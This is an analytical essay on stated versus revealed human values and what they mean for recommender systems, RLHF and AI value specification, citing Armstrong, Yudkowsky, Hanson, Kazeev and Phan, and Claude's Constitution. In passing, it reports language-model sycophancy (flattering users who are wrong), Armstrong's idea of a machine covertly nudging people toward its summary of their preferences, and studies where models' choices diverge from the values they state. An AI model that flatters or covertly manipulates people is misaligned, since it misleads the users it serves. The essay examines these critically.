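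Longer sessions can also mean that a user is better off. If the clips held her interest longer, so that she wanted six instead of five, she would watch six and gain 3.6. With p at 0.5 she also watches six, but gains only 2. Session length is the same in both cases, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to check whether people are more or less satisfied after longer sessions.

### Why the worthiest recommendation can fail

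Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, use a similar model to study which item a person picks, instead of how long she stays. Each item has some enrichment, which is its real value to her, and some temptation, which is its immediate appeal. She chooses the item with the highest score on

λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation,

where λ is the weight she gives to enrichment when choosing.

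A system that recommends only the most enriching items can fail because people can turn them down. One of the three researchers ordered the nearly four-hour film *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do.

Suppose the flyer's λ is 0.25, and her alternative to watching anything is to browse cheap flights. The scores below are invented.

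| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.50 |
| Nature series | 5 | 6 | 5.75 |
| Beach clips | 1 | 9 | 7.00 |
| Browsing cheap flights | 0 | 6 | 4.50 |

If the system recommends only the documentary, she browses flights and gets no enrichment. If it recommends the nature series, she watches it and gets an enrichment of 5. Adding the beach clips would reduce that to 1, because she would pick them instead. If her alternative to watching were better than any video, such as studying for an exam, the system should recommend something dull or nothing.

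Anwar and colleagues' method did better than the alternatives they tested, including recommending by clicks and by ratings, but all the tests were simulations. Some used invented users. Others used real film ratings from the website MovieLens, but the researchers had to simulate which recommendations people accepted because MovieLens has no record of this.

### Weak self-control or display?

Both models treat a gap between what people say and what they click on as a failure of self-control. But the flyer might call documentaries her ideal only because she likes how that sounds. Suppose a documentary is really worth 1 to her and she rates it 8. A system that treats her rating as accurate will infer that she wants documentaries but can't resist beaches, and it will steer her toward something she never wanted.

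Anwar and colleagues assume that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it, because rating takes more thought. This assumption is reasonable, but a person who stops to think also has time to consider how her answer will look. For the MovieLens tests, they assume that ratings reflect enrichment alone. The simulations can therefore show that the method works if people's ratings are honest, but not whether they are.

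Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat the preferences of a user's reflective side as her "actual" ones. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, since no record of her clicks could establish it. Designers who accept it still have to find out what her reflective side wants, and a survey answer may be a poor guide to that.

People's efforts to restrain themselves are better evidence. In *Recommended Selves* (2026), the philosopher Étienne Brown describes an experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues in which people could set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. With no reward for doing so, 78 percent set binding limits and kept them through the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. Accepting a real restriction is hard to explain as a wish to look good, though the participants knew that researchers were studying them.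 The result suggests that many people sincerely want to use their phones less, but it doesn't show that they want different content, such as personal finance instead of celebrity gossip.

An app could help test this by suggesting breaks. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if people tend to leave when a break is suggested, impulse was probably keeping them there. If the flyer stops watching beaches whenever a break gives her time to think, weak self-control is a plausible explanation. If she carries on after every break, she probably just likes beaches.

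Another test would be to let people choose which system to use. Anwar and colleagues predict that users who could choose at the outset would always prefer one that helps them resist temptation. But a user who likes to think of herself as serious might choose it too. Researchers would learn more if changes to the setting took a day to take effect. Someone who only liked the idea of watching documentaries could quietly switch back, while someone who sincerely wanted them would have no reason to cancel them each morning for the following evening, even if beaches tempted her at night.

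### Ideals people have not formed yet

Brown argues that recommendation systems affect whether people can be authentic, which involves at least understanding themselves and acting on the desires they endorse on reflection (Frankfurt's higher-order desires).

Clicks and viewing time are a poor guide to the desires people endorse. If a video plays on someone's screen for twelve seconds, she may enjoy such videos, or she may think they are a waste of time and have stopped only because this one caught her eye. She may be watching because she hates it, or not watching at all because her spouse is talking to her. Brown therefore wants systems to ask people, through surveys or conversation, what they would like to see.

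A system that showed people only what they asked for could make it harder for them to understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realized she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a playlist it called "sapphic". She probably would not have asked for these recommendations beforehand, and her behavior may have been a better guide to her sexuality than anything she could then have said about herself.

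Such discoveries can also be mistaken. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim woman who sees a lot of content aimed at conservative Muslims. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative and starts avoiding her conservative relatives, but the system was mainly responding to her neighborhood. Brown proposes that systems explain their recommendations and ask users about patterns they detect. For example, a system could tell a user that she often watches a certain kind of video and ask whether she wants more. She could then learn from her behavior without having to accept it as her ideal.

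A system that asks users what they ideally want also needs them to answer, and Brown cites research showing that many users see no point in the controls platforms already offer. If few users answer, a platform might have to infer most people's ideals from those few, as Khambatta and colleagues did. The people who answer may be unusually keen to improve themselves or to look as if they are.

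## Correcting value statements as biased reports

A feed built on stated ideals takes users at their word. The opposite approach is to treat a value statement as a measurement with a known kind of error, like the reading on a bathroom scale that always shows two kilos too many, and subtract the error. As a formula,

statement = value + display + noise.

Display is social desirability bias and whatever the speaker adds to protect her self-image. Noise is random variation from sources such as the speaker's mood that day. The approach is appealing because display often has a predictable direction. People are more likely to overstate their generosity than to understate it, so an AI that took every statement literally would repeatedly overestimate how generous people are.

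### Two audiences and one unknown

Suppose a woman says at a fundraising dinner that people like her should give 10 percent of their income to charity. In an anonymous survey she says 6 percent. She actually gives 1 percent.

Some of the gap between her two answers could be noise. If each answer is typically off by 2 points, answers at least 4 points apart would turn up about one time in six even if she put on no more display in public than in private. Asking 100 people in both settings would cut the typical error in the average gap to about 0.3 points. So noise is manageable, and we can suppose that her 4 points are real:

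10 − 6 = (value + public display) − (value + private display) = 4.

Her value cancels out of this equation, so the comparison shows that her display differs by 4 points between the two audiences. It doesn't show how much display remains in the survey, where she is still her own audience, as she would be in a list experiment.

Her giving doesn't settle the matter either, because she may fall short of what she values. That possible shortfall is a fourth unknown, and we have only three figures. Each row below fits everything she said and did.

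| Her value | Private display | Public display | Shortfall in giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 3% | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| 1% | 5 | 9 | 0 |

A helpful assistant might offer to set up a monthly donation if the first row is right, but it should leave her alone if the last row is right. The model can give only a range, from 1 to 6 percent, and even that depends on assumptions. If she gave her 1 percent at an office collection with colleagues watching, the gift was partly display too, and her value could be below 1 percent.

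Subtracting only the 4 points we can measure also requires assuming that she is more truthful in private. The dinner may have led her to exaggerate, but it may also have made her think harder about what she owes other people. The mirror in Batson's experiments allowed the same two interpretations.

### Ratings with no preference behind them

This problem already affects reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a language model's answers and companies train the model to produce answers that people would rate highly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check whether these ratings express preferences at all before combining them. One person rated the same exchange, in which a user says "Hello" and the AI offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In the formula's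 terms, such a rating may contain only error, so correcting it would not recover a value.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone gave the same exchange two scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference and 14 reflected a preference the person had put together on the spot. The sample includes only inconsistent ratings, so it doesn't show how common either problem is. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful requests to an AI were. When two requests meant the same thing but were worded differently, the same person's scores differed by more than 15 points 29 percent of the time.

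These errors did not average out, because people who rated less consistently also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests. Inconsistent raters may not be more lenient, since someone who clicked at random would average about 50, which would look like leniency if careful raters scored most requests above 50. Even then, random error would bias the result.

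One response is to build a more detailed statistical model, with separate error terms for each rater and each question. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but argue that different kinds of answers need different treatment. For example, developers should discard an answer that reflects no preference, and reword a question that people misread. For the donor, a more detailed model would include a term for private display, but the data still wouldn't be enough to estimate its size.

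Consistency checks won't detect it either. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly reliable. A donor who says 6 percent in every anonymous survey because she likes to think of herself as a 6 percent person will look just as reliable.

### Trusting regret

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behavior alone can't determine what a person values, has looked for statements that a machine could rely on more than others, and one candidate is stated regret. *Normative assumptions* gives the example of someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone at random. He says he is happy if he gets the sword and unhappy if he gets the phone. If we assume that stated regret is accurate, we can conclude that he prefers the sword.

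Armstrong points out that this doesn't rule out a stranger explanation, in which the man wants the sword, wants to lie about it, and is so bad at pursuing his goals that he tells the truth by mistake. Watching whether he tries to get the sword would help distinguish the two explanations. If his efforts match his words over many trials, the simplest explanation is that he is rational and wants it.

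Armstrong's more serious objection is that people don't always mean the regret they express. A man who has just received a phone from a beloved but formal relative will probably say he is delighted, even if he isn't. So the machine needs rules for when to trust expressed regret, and those rules may be complicated. If they are, the machine can no longer identify the sensible explanation by its simplicity, because it again has trouble telling a complicated bias from a real value. Armstrong also warns against building a machine that merely minimizes regret, since it might persuade the donor that 1 percent is enough.

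### Asking people which statements are lies

Armstrong also considers collecting statements that people have labeled as honest or misleading and training a machine to discount the misleading ones. He objects in a later part of *Normative assumptions* that this is "just asking humans again, at a meta level". If we doubt someone who says "I am not racist", we have no better reason to believe her when she adds that she was telling the truth.

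Using other people as judges doesn't end the regress, because their labels depend on their own biases. Suppose the judges also say 6 percent but give 1 percent, and consider themselves sincere. They will label the donor's survey answer honest, and the machine will learn that answers like hers need no correction.

Armstrong would instead begin with the emotions and the stories about themselves that people consider important. Developers would train an AI to recognize these, then let it use them to interpret people's answers and ask further questions. Armstrong agrees that this training also relies on human labels, but replies that everything we train an AI on is in some sense a human answer, and that some ways of using those answers work better than others. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants a method free of human judgment. But he only suspects that his method would be more stable, and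 offers no test of it.

### Lie detectors

Armstrong has also suggested training an AI to detect lies about facts, where we can check the truth, and then applying it to statements about values. He noticed that people who claim values they plainly lack often grimace or hesitate, even though nobody can look up their real values. He thinks people have a mental model of their values that feels like a fact to them, so lying about it triggers the same reactions as any other lie. The proposal rests on the normative assumption that the two kinds of lying are alike.

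Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023) came close to testing this in *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*. They trained two sizes of a small language model on true and false statements of three kinds: memories, plans, and opinions on topics such as abortion. Models trained on opinions correctly classified 81 to 83 percent of new opinions, compared with 49 to 53 percent for models trained only on memories and plans, which is about the same as guessing.

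An analysis of the wording suggests a reason. Honest descriptions of plans contained more concrete words than false ones, perhaps because people who really intend to do something have thought about the details. Honest statements of opinion were instead more abstract than false ones, possibly because people giving their real views were weighing arguments. A detector that had learned to treat concrete language as a sign of honesty would therefore tend to classify insincere opinions as honest.

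More recent results are also discouraging. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) asked people to write arguments for claims such as that eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion, and counted an argument as deceptive if it contradicted what the writer believed. Several detectors that had done well on other collections of lies performed near chance on these arguments. Large language models usually judged the arguments truthful and, when asked why, often cited accurate facts or expressions of personal opinion. Nearly every value statement expresses a personal opinion, so a model applying that standard would judge nearly all of them honest.

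These writers were following instructions and had little to lose, and the detectors saw only text. Armstrong's grimaces might reveal more. But even a perfect lie detector would miss people who believe what they say about themselves. If the donor sincerely thinks of herself as someone who favors 6 percent, she isn't lying when she says so. The detector might catch the extra 4 points she adds at dinner, but we could already measure those by comparing her two answers.

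### When a shift counts as a bias

The formula counts display as error, but Armstrong's variations on the anchoring experiment cast doubt on that. By his reasoning, a 4-point rise in the donor's stated figure would be a bias if a random number caused it, but a reasonable response if a public insult or compliment did.

His explanation is that people understand themselves through stories with a few important emotions, such as pride and shame, rather than through hundreds of small preferences. Such a story has room for public humiliation but not for a random number heard in a quiet classroom. A reader of Armstrong's essay added that almost any bias could be a value if the person enjoyed it. Someone who loved having random numbers influence her might gladly pay for the experience, just as other people pay for the cinema. We need an account of what people care about to call her irrational.

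So the 4 points that the donor adds in public are an error only if we want to know how much she thinks people should give. A machine that discarded them altogether might publish her donation records to encourage her to give more, and fail to predict how upset she would be.

People don't agree on where to draw this line. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that judgments of what is rational vary between cultures, and that people assess even their own values differently when the order of the questions changes. The size of a correction therefore depends partly on who makes it and how they ask.

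### Values that people acquire by signaling

The formula also assumes that value and display are separate. Wei Dai, a writer on AI and philosophy, questioned this in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009). In Dai's model, an unconscious part of the mind wants health, sex, status and power. It can't control what the person does or says, but it can change what the conscious part cares about. To gain status, it might make someone fall in love with number theory. He would sincerely say that he loves mathematics for its own sake. Years later he might decide that mathematics is a waste of time and take up philanthropy, unaware that the pursuit of status had led him to both.

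Dai asks whose preferences a machine should serve. If we treat the whole person as one agent, his love of mathematics is only a means to status. If we count only the conscious part, the answer depends on when we ask, which seems arbitrary. Dai also mentions a compromise but sees no clear rationale for it.

The model is speculative, and a commenter objected that mathematics brings too little status to explain how many talented people devote themselves to it. But the idea doesn't require unconscious scheming. In 2019 Dai suggested that many of our apparent values come from the need to signal virtue, because it is much easier to signal a value one really has. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* proposes another mechanism, a built-in "Approval Reward" in the human brain that plays a large role in morality and self-image. If approval is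 rewarding in this way, people praised for generosity could come to value generosity itself. A related effect is that people who argue for something they don't believe may come to believe it. To account for this, Velutharambath and colleagues began asking about beliefs both before and after the writing task in their study.

If Dai is right, subtracting the display could remove a real value. Suppose the donor at first values a gift of 1 percent but says 10 percent in public, and each year her value moves a fifth of the remaining distance toward what she says. After five years, she values a gift of about 7 percent. A machine that measured the display as 9 points at the start and kept subtracting 9 would still estimate her value at 1 percent.

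### Keeping what survives without an audience

A defender of correction can reply that it doesn't matter where a value came from. Another of Dai's commenters observed that chance partly determines whom we fall in love with, and we love them no less for it. On this view, a machine should subtract only the part of a statement that depends on its audience, and keep measuring because the right correction changes as the person does.

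Ghafouri and colleagues list signs of a genuine preference that could help. Such a preference is stable over time and across different wordings of a question, fits the person's related attitudes, and predicts what she does. If the donor's giving rises to 7 percent, including gifts that nobody else will hear about, a machine should stop treating her generosity as display. This seems to me the best available answer to Dai, since it lets a value that began as a signal count in full once the person has come to hold it.

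However, someone can sincerely mean to give 6 percent and keep failing. A machine that judged sincerity by behavior would mistake her weakness for insincerity.

It also leaves open how long a value must last without an audience. Suppose the donor moves to a town where nobody cares about charity, and her value slips back toward 1 percent at the same rate as it rose. A test would measure it at about 7 percent in the first week and about 3 percent after five years. Both results would be accurate, so the designer would have to decide which one the machine should act on.

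## Treating aspirations as targets for an AI

The donor at the fundraising dinner may be describing the person she hopes to become, and correcting for whatever she added to look good would then treat that hope as an error. Some writers on AI think a machine should help people move toward such ideals, or live up to them itself.

### An argument from 2003

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, argued about this in July 2003 on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technology enthusiasts. Yudkowsky claimed that if you asked people what kind of person they wanted to be, they would say altruism was the most important part of them. He saw no reason for him, or any friend of theirs, to contradict them. Hanson (2003), in *Re: Why Does Self-Discovery Require a Journey?*, agreed that most people believe they want to do good for their tribe. He thought this belief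 affected what they said and some of what they did in front of others, but little else.

They also disagreed about whether people would choose status or the good of the tribe if someone briefly and privately gave them good evidence about the choice. Hanson expected them to choose status. Yudkowsky expected them to choose the tribe, or at least to feel guilty if they didn't. Hanson accepted that many would feel guilty but doubted that this showed what they would want on further reflection. He concluded that when a person is complex and contradictory, which of her preferences are "real" is partly a matter of definition. This is close to what Armstrong and Mindermann later called a normative assumption.

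Three days later, Hanson (2003) pointed out in *The End of Hypocrisy?* that some people's ideals are racial purity, uncompromising revenge on old enemies, or a natural world without humans. He suspected that ideals vary more from person to person than actions do. If so, a machine that helped everyone live up to their ideals might cause more conflict than one that left people as they were.

Hanson also asked whether people who became less hypocritical would start living up to their ideals or lower their ideals to match how they act, and whether either change would be good. Anyone who builds an AI to serve stated ideals has to answer both questions on behalf of its users.

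### The people we wished we were

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want under better conditions. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision without helping him. Yudkowsky calls the sense in which Fred wants box B his "volition". The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had "grown up farther together" and were "more the people we wished we were". It would act where those wishes agreed.

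The clause about "the people we wished we were" makes aspirations part of the AI's target. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and that this hope will deepen over the years. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

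This procedure could in principle distinguish aspiration from display, because it relies on predictions about a person rather than on what they say. The flyer's wish to fly less would count if it would grow stronger as she learned more, but presumably not if it would disappear once her friends stopped caring about flights. But the test requires an extremely accurate model of her mind, which nobody has.

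Yudkowsky's safeguards reflect this difficulty. He wants the AI to require much stronger evidence before pushing people toward something than before stopping them from doing something they would regret. For example, there might be an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI should leave the matter pending and call a programmer, or shut down.

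In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote about applying a similar idea to himself. He once felt a surge of pleasure at having power, regarded it as something his brain was doing to him, and waited for it to pass. He argued that deciding which parts of one's brain count as "me" is a moral question that no test on brain tissue could settle, which is close to Hanson's point about definition. Hanson replied that a mind contains shifting coalitions, and that we should be as skeptical of a coalition that calls itself the "real me" as of a part of the United States that calls itself the "real America".

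Even a sincere wish to change oneself can be a mistake. One reader described purging much of her personality as a small child, then panicking and building a new one from whatever was available. Yudkowsky said he had gone through something similar in his late teens and had to undo it.

### Giving ideals some weight

Stuart Armstrong proposed a middle course in 2019. He would collect many small preferences, such as wanting to be rich rather than poor, weight each by how strongly the person holds it, and combine them. Meta-preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, would raise or lower the weights of other preferences without replacing them. A weak meta-preference, such as a vague wish to follow some formal standard of behavior, need not override a strong ordinary preference, such as a strong love for a particular person.

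Suppose, with invented weights, that a woman has $56 a week to spare. Her preference for spending it on herself has a weight of 5, and her preference for giving it away has a weight of 2. If each extra dollar matters less the more she has already put toward the same purpose, a machine might choose the split that maximizes

5 × ln(spending) + 2 × ln(giving).

This divides the money in proportion to the weights, so she spends $40 and gives $16. Suppose her wish to be more generous raises the weight on giving from 2 to 3. The table compares this with a machine that acts only on her professed ideal of giving away as much as she spends on herself.

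| What the machine serves | Weights for spending and giving | Spending | Giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her ordinary preferences | 5 and 2 | $40 | $16 |
| Those preferences, adjusted by her wish | 5 and 3 | $35 | $21 |
| Her professed ideal | 5 and 5 | $28 | $28 |

If her talk of generosity is only for show, the right amount is $16, and the adjusted version gives $5 too much. If she fully means her ideal, the right amount is $28, and the adjusted version gives $7 too little. Either of the other two machines could be wrong by $12. The adjusted version therefore limits the possible error when nobody knows how sincere she is.

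The machine still has to measure how strong her wish is. Armstrong locates preferences in people's mental models rather than their behavior, and the obvious way to learn about those models is to ask them. But he warns that a question can create a new preference, so he favors short hypothetical questions that disturb people's thinking as little as possible.

Some preferences are also about who a person is. Armstrong distinguishes wanting to understand black holes oneself from wanting some human to understand them. Similarly, a machine that quietly moved $5 a week to charity would help the charity, but the woman might not feel she had become more generous. Armstrong thinks such identity preferences may be more fragile than others. He suggests that a machine could judge its plans mainly by whichever identity preference they satisfy least, so success with one couldn't easily make up for neglecting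 another.

### Holding the machine to the ideal

An AI can also live up to human ideals itself, whether or not it helps people do so. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, want developers to train AI to be competent, subject to strict requirements of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They call this a floor and describe it as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to encounter. Above the floor, an AI should adapt to local customs and to reasonable disagreements, such as how to balance economic growth against conservation.

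Kazeev and Phan's main evidence for a gap between aspirations and behavior is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. People say they want AI to be honest, but when they rate its answers, they reward agreement more reliably than correction. Training on those ratings therefore produces flattery. Kazeev and Phan would instead judge a medical recommendation by whether patients recover, and honesty partly by whether the confidence a model expresses matches its internal probabilities.

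People who praise honesty in surveys may sincerely aspire to it or just give the answer that sounds good. They may also want honest answers but fail to recognize them. Kazeev and Phan note that people who rate answers outside their expertise often rely on fluency and confidence, so someone could reward a false answer while trying to reward a true one. To investigate why a person who praises honesty rewards a false answer, researchers could tell them which answer is false and offer them a strictly honest assistant that takes a day to switch off.

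| Why she rewards flattery | Answer she prefers once she knows which is false | The strictly honest assistant |
|---|---|---|
| She can't recognize it | The true one | She accepts it |
| She wants honesty but finds flattery hard to resist | The flattering one | She accepts it |
| She praises honesty only for show | The flattering one | She declines it |

Sycophancy by itself is consistent with all three rows. The evidence that people resist correction most when it threatens their identity counts against the first row as a complete explanation, but doesn't distinguish between the other two. I suspect display plays a smaller part here than in statements such as "I am honest", because saying that AI should be honest claims no virtue for the speaker. But people may also find it easy to say because they are imagining the AI correcting somebody else.

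Kazeev and Phan have another argument that does not depend on the praise being sincere. They point out that accuracy and competence help people achieve almost any goal, and that developers can check both against something other than public approval. This argument also explains why they accept some stated values and not others. They cite an estimate that roughly 30 percent of adults worldwide believe children need physical punishment. That belief is also a stated value, and some parents may even wish they were stricter, but they exclude it from the floor because they require an external standard, not just aspiration.

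Kazeev and Phan also disagree with Yudkowsky about lies that idealized people would approve of. An AI that followed extrapolated volition might tell such lies, but Kazeev and Phan would still forbid them.

### Norms that people negotiate

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that an AI should simply satisfy preferences, partly because preferences change and depend on context. They argue that each AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

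This makes it less important to know whether a person means what she says. Suppose travelers, airlines and people threatened by climate change agree that a travel assistant must show the emissions of every flight. A traveler may have agreed only because refusing would have looked bad, but she has still accepted the rule, and the others can hold her to it, much as they could hold her to a reluctant promise.

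But negotiators also have incentives to misrepresent their values, since they can gain by exaggerating how much they care about something they plan to concede. Kazeev and Phan object that people with harmful values may negotiate harmful rules. Including everyone affected would partly address this, since the likely victims could refuse. But a persecuted minority may have too little power to refuse, and children can't easily take part.

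### A published ideal used in training

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long statement of the values it wants its Claude models to have. *Living constitutions* (2026), which proposes a version the public would help write, reports that Anthropic's original constitution of 2022 had fewer than 350 words.

The new document is openly aspirational. Its lead authors, Askell and Carlsmith, write that Claude's behavior may not always match its ideals, and that Anthropic will report where it doesn't. They hope Claude will treat safety and ethics as "ideals to strive for" even where its current behavior falls short. They also say that people at Anthropic often fail to meet their own ideals and don't want to pass their flaws on to Claude.

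Honesty is the clearest case. Many people think it is fine to say you love a gift that you dislike. Askell and Carlsmith don't want Claude to tell even white lies like this, though it may keep its opinions to itself. They ask for more honesty than most people practice or many people think is required.

The constitution resembles the husband's shopping list in Anscombe's example more than the detective's record of what he buys. If Claude lies, that doesn't make the document false, and the developers should correct the model. The constitution differs from an ordinary corporate values statement because Anthropic uses it in training, so it can help produce the behavior it describes. Anthropic also has commercial reasons to look principled, and publishing ideals is easy. The promise to report failures gives outsiders more evidence, although they depend partly on the company to find and disclose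 those failures.

### Whether models act on the values they state

Researchers have compared language models' general statements about values with their choices in particular cases. In an early study, *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 a questionnaire about moral principles, then asked them to judge specific acts, such as copying a classmate's exam answers. Each model was fairly consistent within each test, but its principles often conflicted with its judgments.

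*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models on 3,000 situations that people had described on Reddit. The models chose among pieces of advice that reflected different values, and filled in a standard values questionnaire. The correlation between their choices and their questionnaire answers was only 0.32 on average. It was 0.41 for the 47 people whose answers the researchers kept, so the models were not much less consistent than humans.

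These correlations are imprecise because each compares scores on just ten values. One model's result of 0.32, for example, is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. Averaging over ten models helps little because they chose nearly identical advice. A mismatch also isn't necessarily hypocrisy, since someone can rank kindness above security in general and still recommend the secure option to a stranger asking about a pension.

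How researchers ask models about their values greatly affects how well the answers match the models' choices. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied 24 models using 16 values taken from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. When general questions forced the models to choose between two values, the resulting rankings often agreed poorly with their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. Agreement rose when the models could also answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the general questions. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. The forced choices had apparently produced rankings where the model had no firm preference, as can happen when surveys require people without an opinion to give one.

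But when the models could also avoid choosing in the dilemmas, many did so nearly every time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. Too few choices remained to support a ranking. A single figure for how well a model lives up to its stated values therefore depends as much on the test as on the model.

Reminding models of their ideals did not reliably help. When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of values into its instructions, agreement often fell, and it fell consistently for the Claude models. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, found that gaps between models' stated values and the dialogue they wrote persisted even when the models first reasoned about their values. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue worked better than intervening in the reasoning.

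Developers can still use an ideal as a target despite these results, just as a resolution can be a good one even if someone breaks it. But the results show that developers can't judge whether training has worked by asking a model what it values. They need to observe its behavior and check whether the gap between that behavior and the ideal shrinks from one version to the next.

### Ideals that nobody expected to enforce

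People can hold high ideals partly because nothing happens when they state them. That would change if an AI acted on their statements. The voter who got $0.50 of satisfaction from supporting a $10 levy would probably stop speaking up for the environment if an AI collected the $10 every time she did.

We can adapt the voting rule to show when. Let f be how far the machine goes toward carrying out what she says, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). She keeps saying it when

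e > f × (m − b),

where, as before, e is her satisfaction, m is her loss and b is what the result is worth to her. If the result is worth nothing to her, she falls silent once f reaches 0.05. If it is worth $9, she keeps speaking until f reaches 0.5. If it is worth more than $10, she never has a reason to stop.

Developers could use this by telling people how far the machine will act on their words and seeing who takes them back. Some people do want others to enforce their ideals, as those who set binding limits on their phones show. However, like the threat of shame, this method may also silence someone who sincerely hopes to change but expects to lapse, and the machine would then miss an ideal she holds.

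### Helping people against their will

An AI that acts on a person's aspirations may overrule what she currently wants. Yudkowsky warns that humans are bad at predicting what their friends would want, and too eager to interfere for other people's own good. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thinks the friend's decision should stand. But he makes an exception for dangerous wishes and very powerful machines. He does not think it would help Fred to give him a genie that explains why a wish is deadly and then grants it because Fred insists.

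Armstrong's proposal shows how tempting manipulation can be. He suggested that if a machine had worked out a safe summary of someone's preferences, we might want it to nudge that person subtly toward accepting the summary, since people tend to rebel when a machine tells them what they truly want. A reader objected that the person would rebel even more if they discovered the nudging.

Kazeev and Phan rule out such deception even when it brings good results. They point out that a machine judged only by results would learn that comforting lies often work, because inflated confidence in a treatment makes patients more likely to stick to it. Askell and Carlsmith likewise want Claude to care about people's long-term wellbeing while respecting their right to run their own lives. They accept reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not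 want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if she has said she wants to improve.

An honest assistant could remind the flyer of her resolution and then book the flight if she still wants it. This leaves the decision with her when she is most tempted, which is hard on someone in the position of Frankfurt's unwilling addict. She could instead ask the assistant in advance to make her wait a day before booking. She would then have chosen the restriction herself, and she could remove it later with a clear head.

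### When the ideal is revenge

When people hold bad ideals, their failure to act on them protects others. A man who vows revenge on his neighbors but never acts on it would be more dangerous if an AI assistant pursued the vow for him. Yudkowsky's treatment of Fred works because Fred hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hoped to become someone who never forgives, the same clause could strengthen his wish to kill Steve.

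Yudkowsky would reply that Fred's wish is only one of many. The AI he proposes would act on wishes that cohere across humanity and would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, so opposition from Steve and others should count heavily. He also expects that people would be kinder if they knew more and had grown up together. Hanson's observation that ideals vary more than actions gives some reason to doubt this hope about human nature.

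Kazeev and Phan's floor would stop an AI from helping Fred commit murder, because murder is illegal. It is less clear how the floor handles ideals that people can pursue honestly, competently and within the law. Kazeev and Phan say their commitments keep an AI from endorsing caste segregation, but a family can refuse to let its children marry outside their caste without breaking any law or saying anything false. Kazeev and Phan allow for further limits on lawful but harmful requests, but those limits would have to come from a view about harm, which accuracy and lawfulness don't provide.

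### Room to fall short

People often profess strict standards but expect others to forgive some lapses. For example, they say that lying is always wrong and then praise a dull wedding speech. An AI that enforced these standards literally would impose rules that nobody meant to live under. Hanson similarly suggested that a "totalitarian democracy" would reduce hypocrisy. People vote for their ideals, so the more of life they governed by voting, the more they would have to live by those ideals.

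This slack also gives people room to aim high, as Christensen and colleagues argued about companies. Armstrong's weights preserve some of the slack, since the woman who professes an even split gives $21 instead of $28.

The objection is much weaker when the ideal applies to the AI's own conduct. An AI that never tells white lies doesn't stop people from telling them to one another. Even so, Kazeev and Phan think absolute integrity is unrealistic, because users would abandon an assistant that scolded them for requesting a sales pitch. They think it should write a persuasive pitch but refuse to invent a customer's testimonial. An assistant that followed this rule could book the flyer's trip to Lisbon without lecturing her, and would refuse only if she asked it to make up evidence that she had stayed at home.
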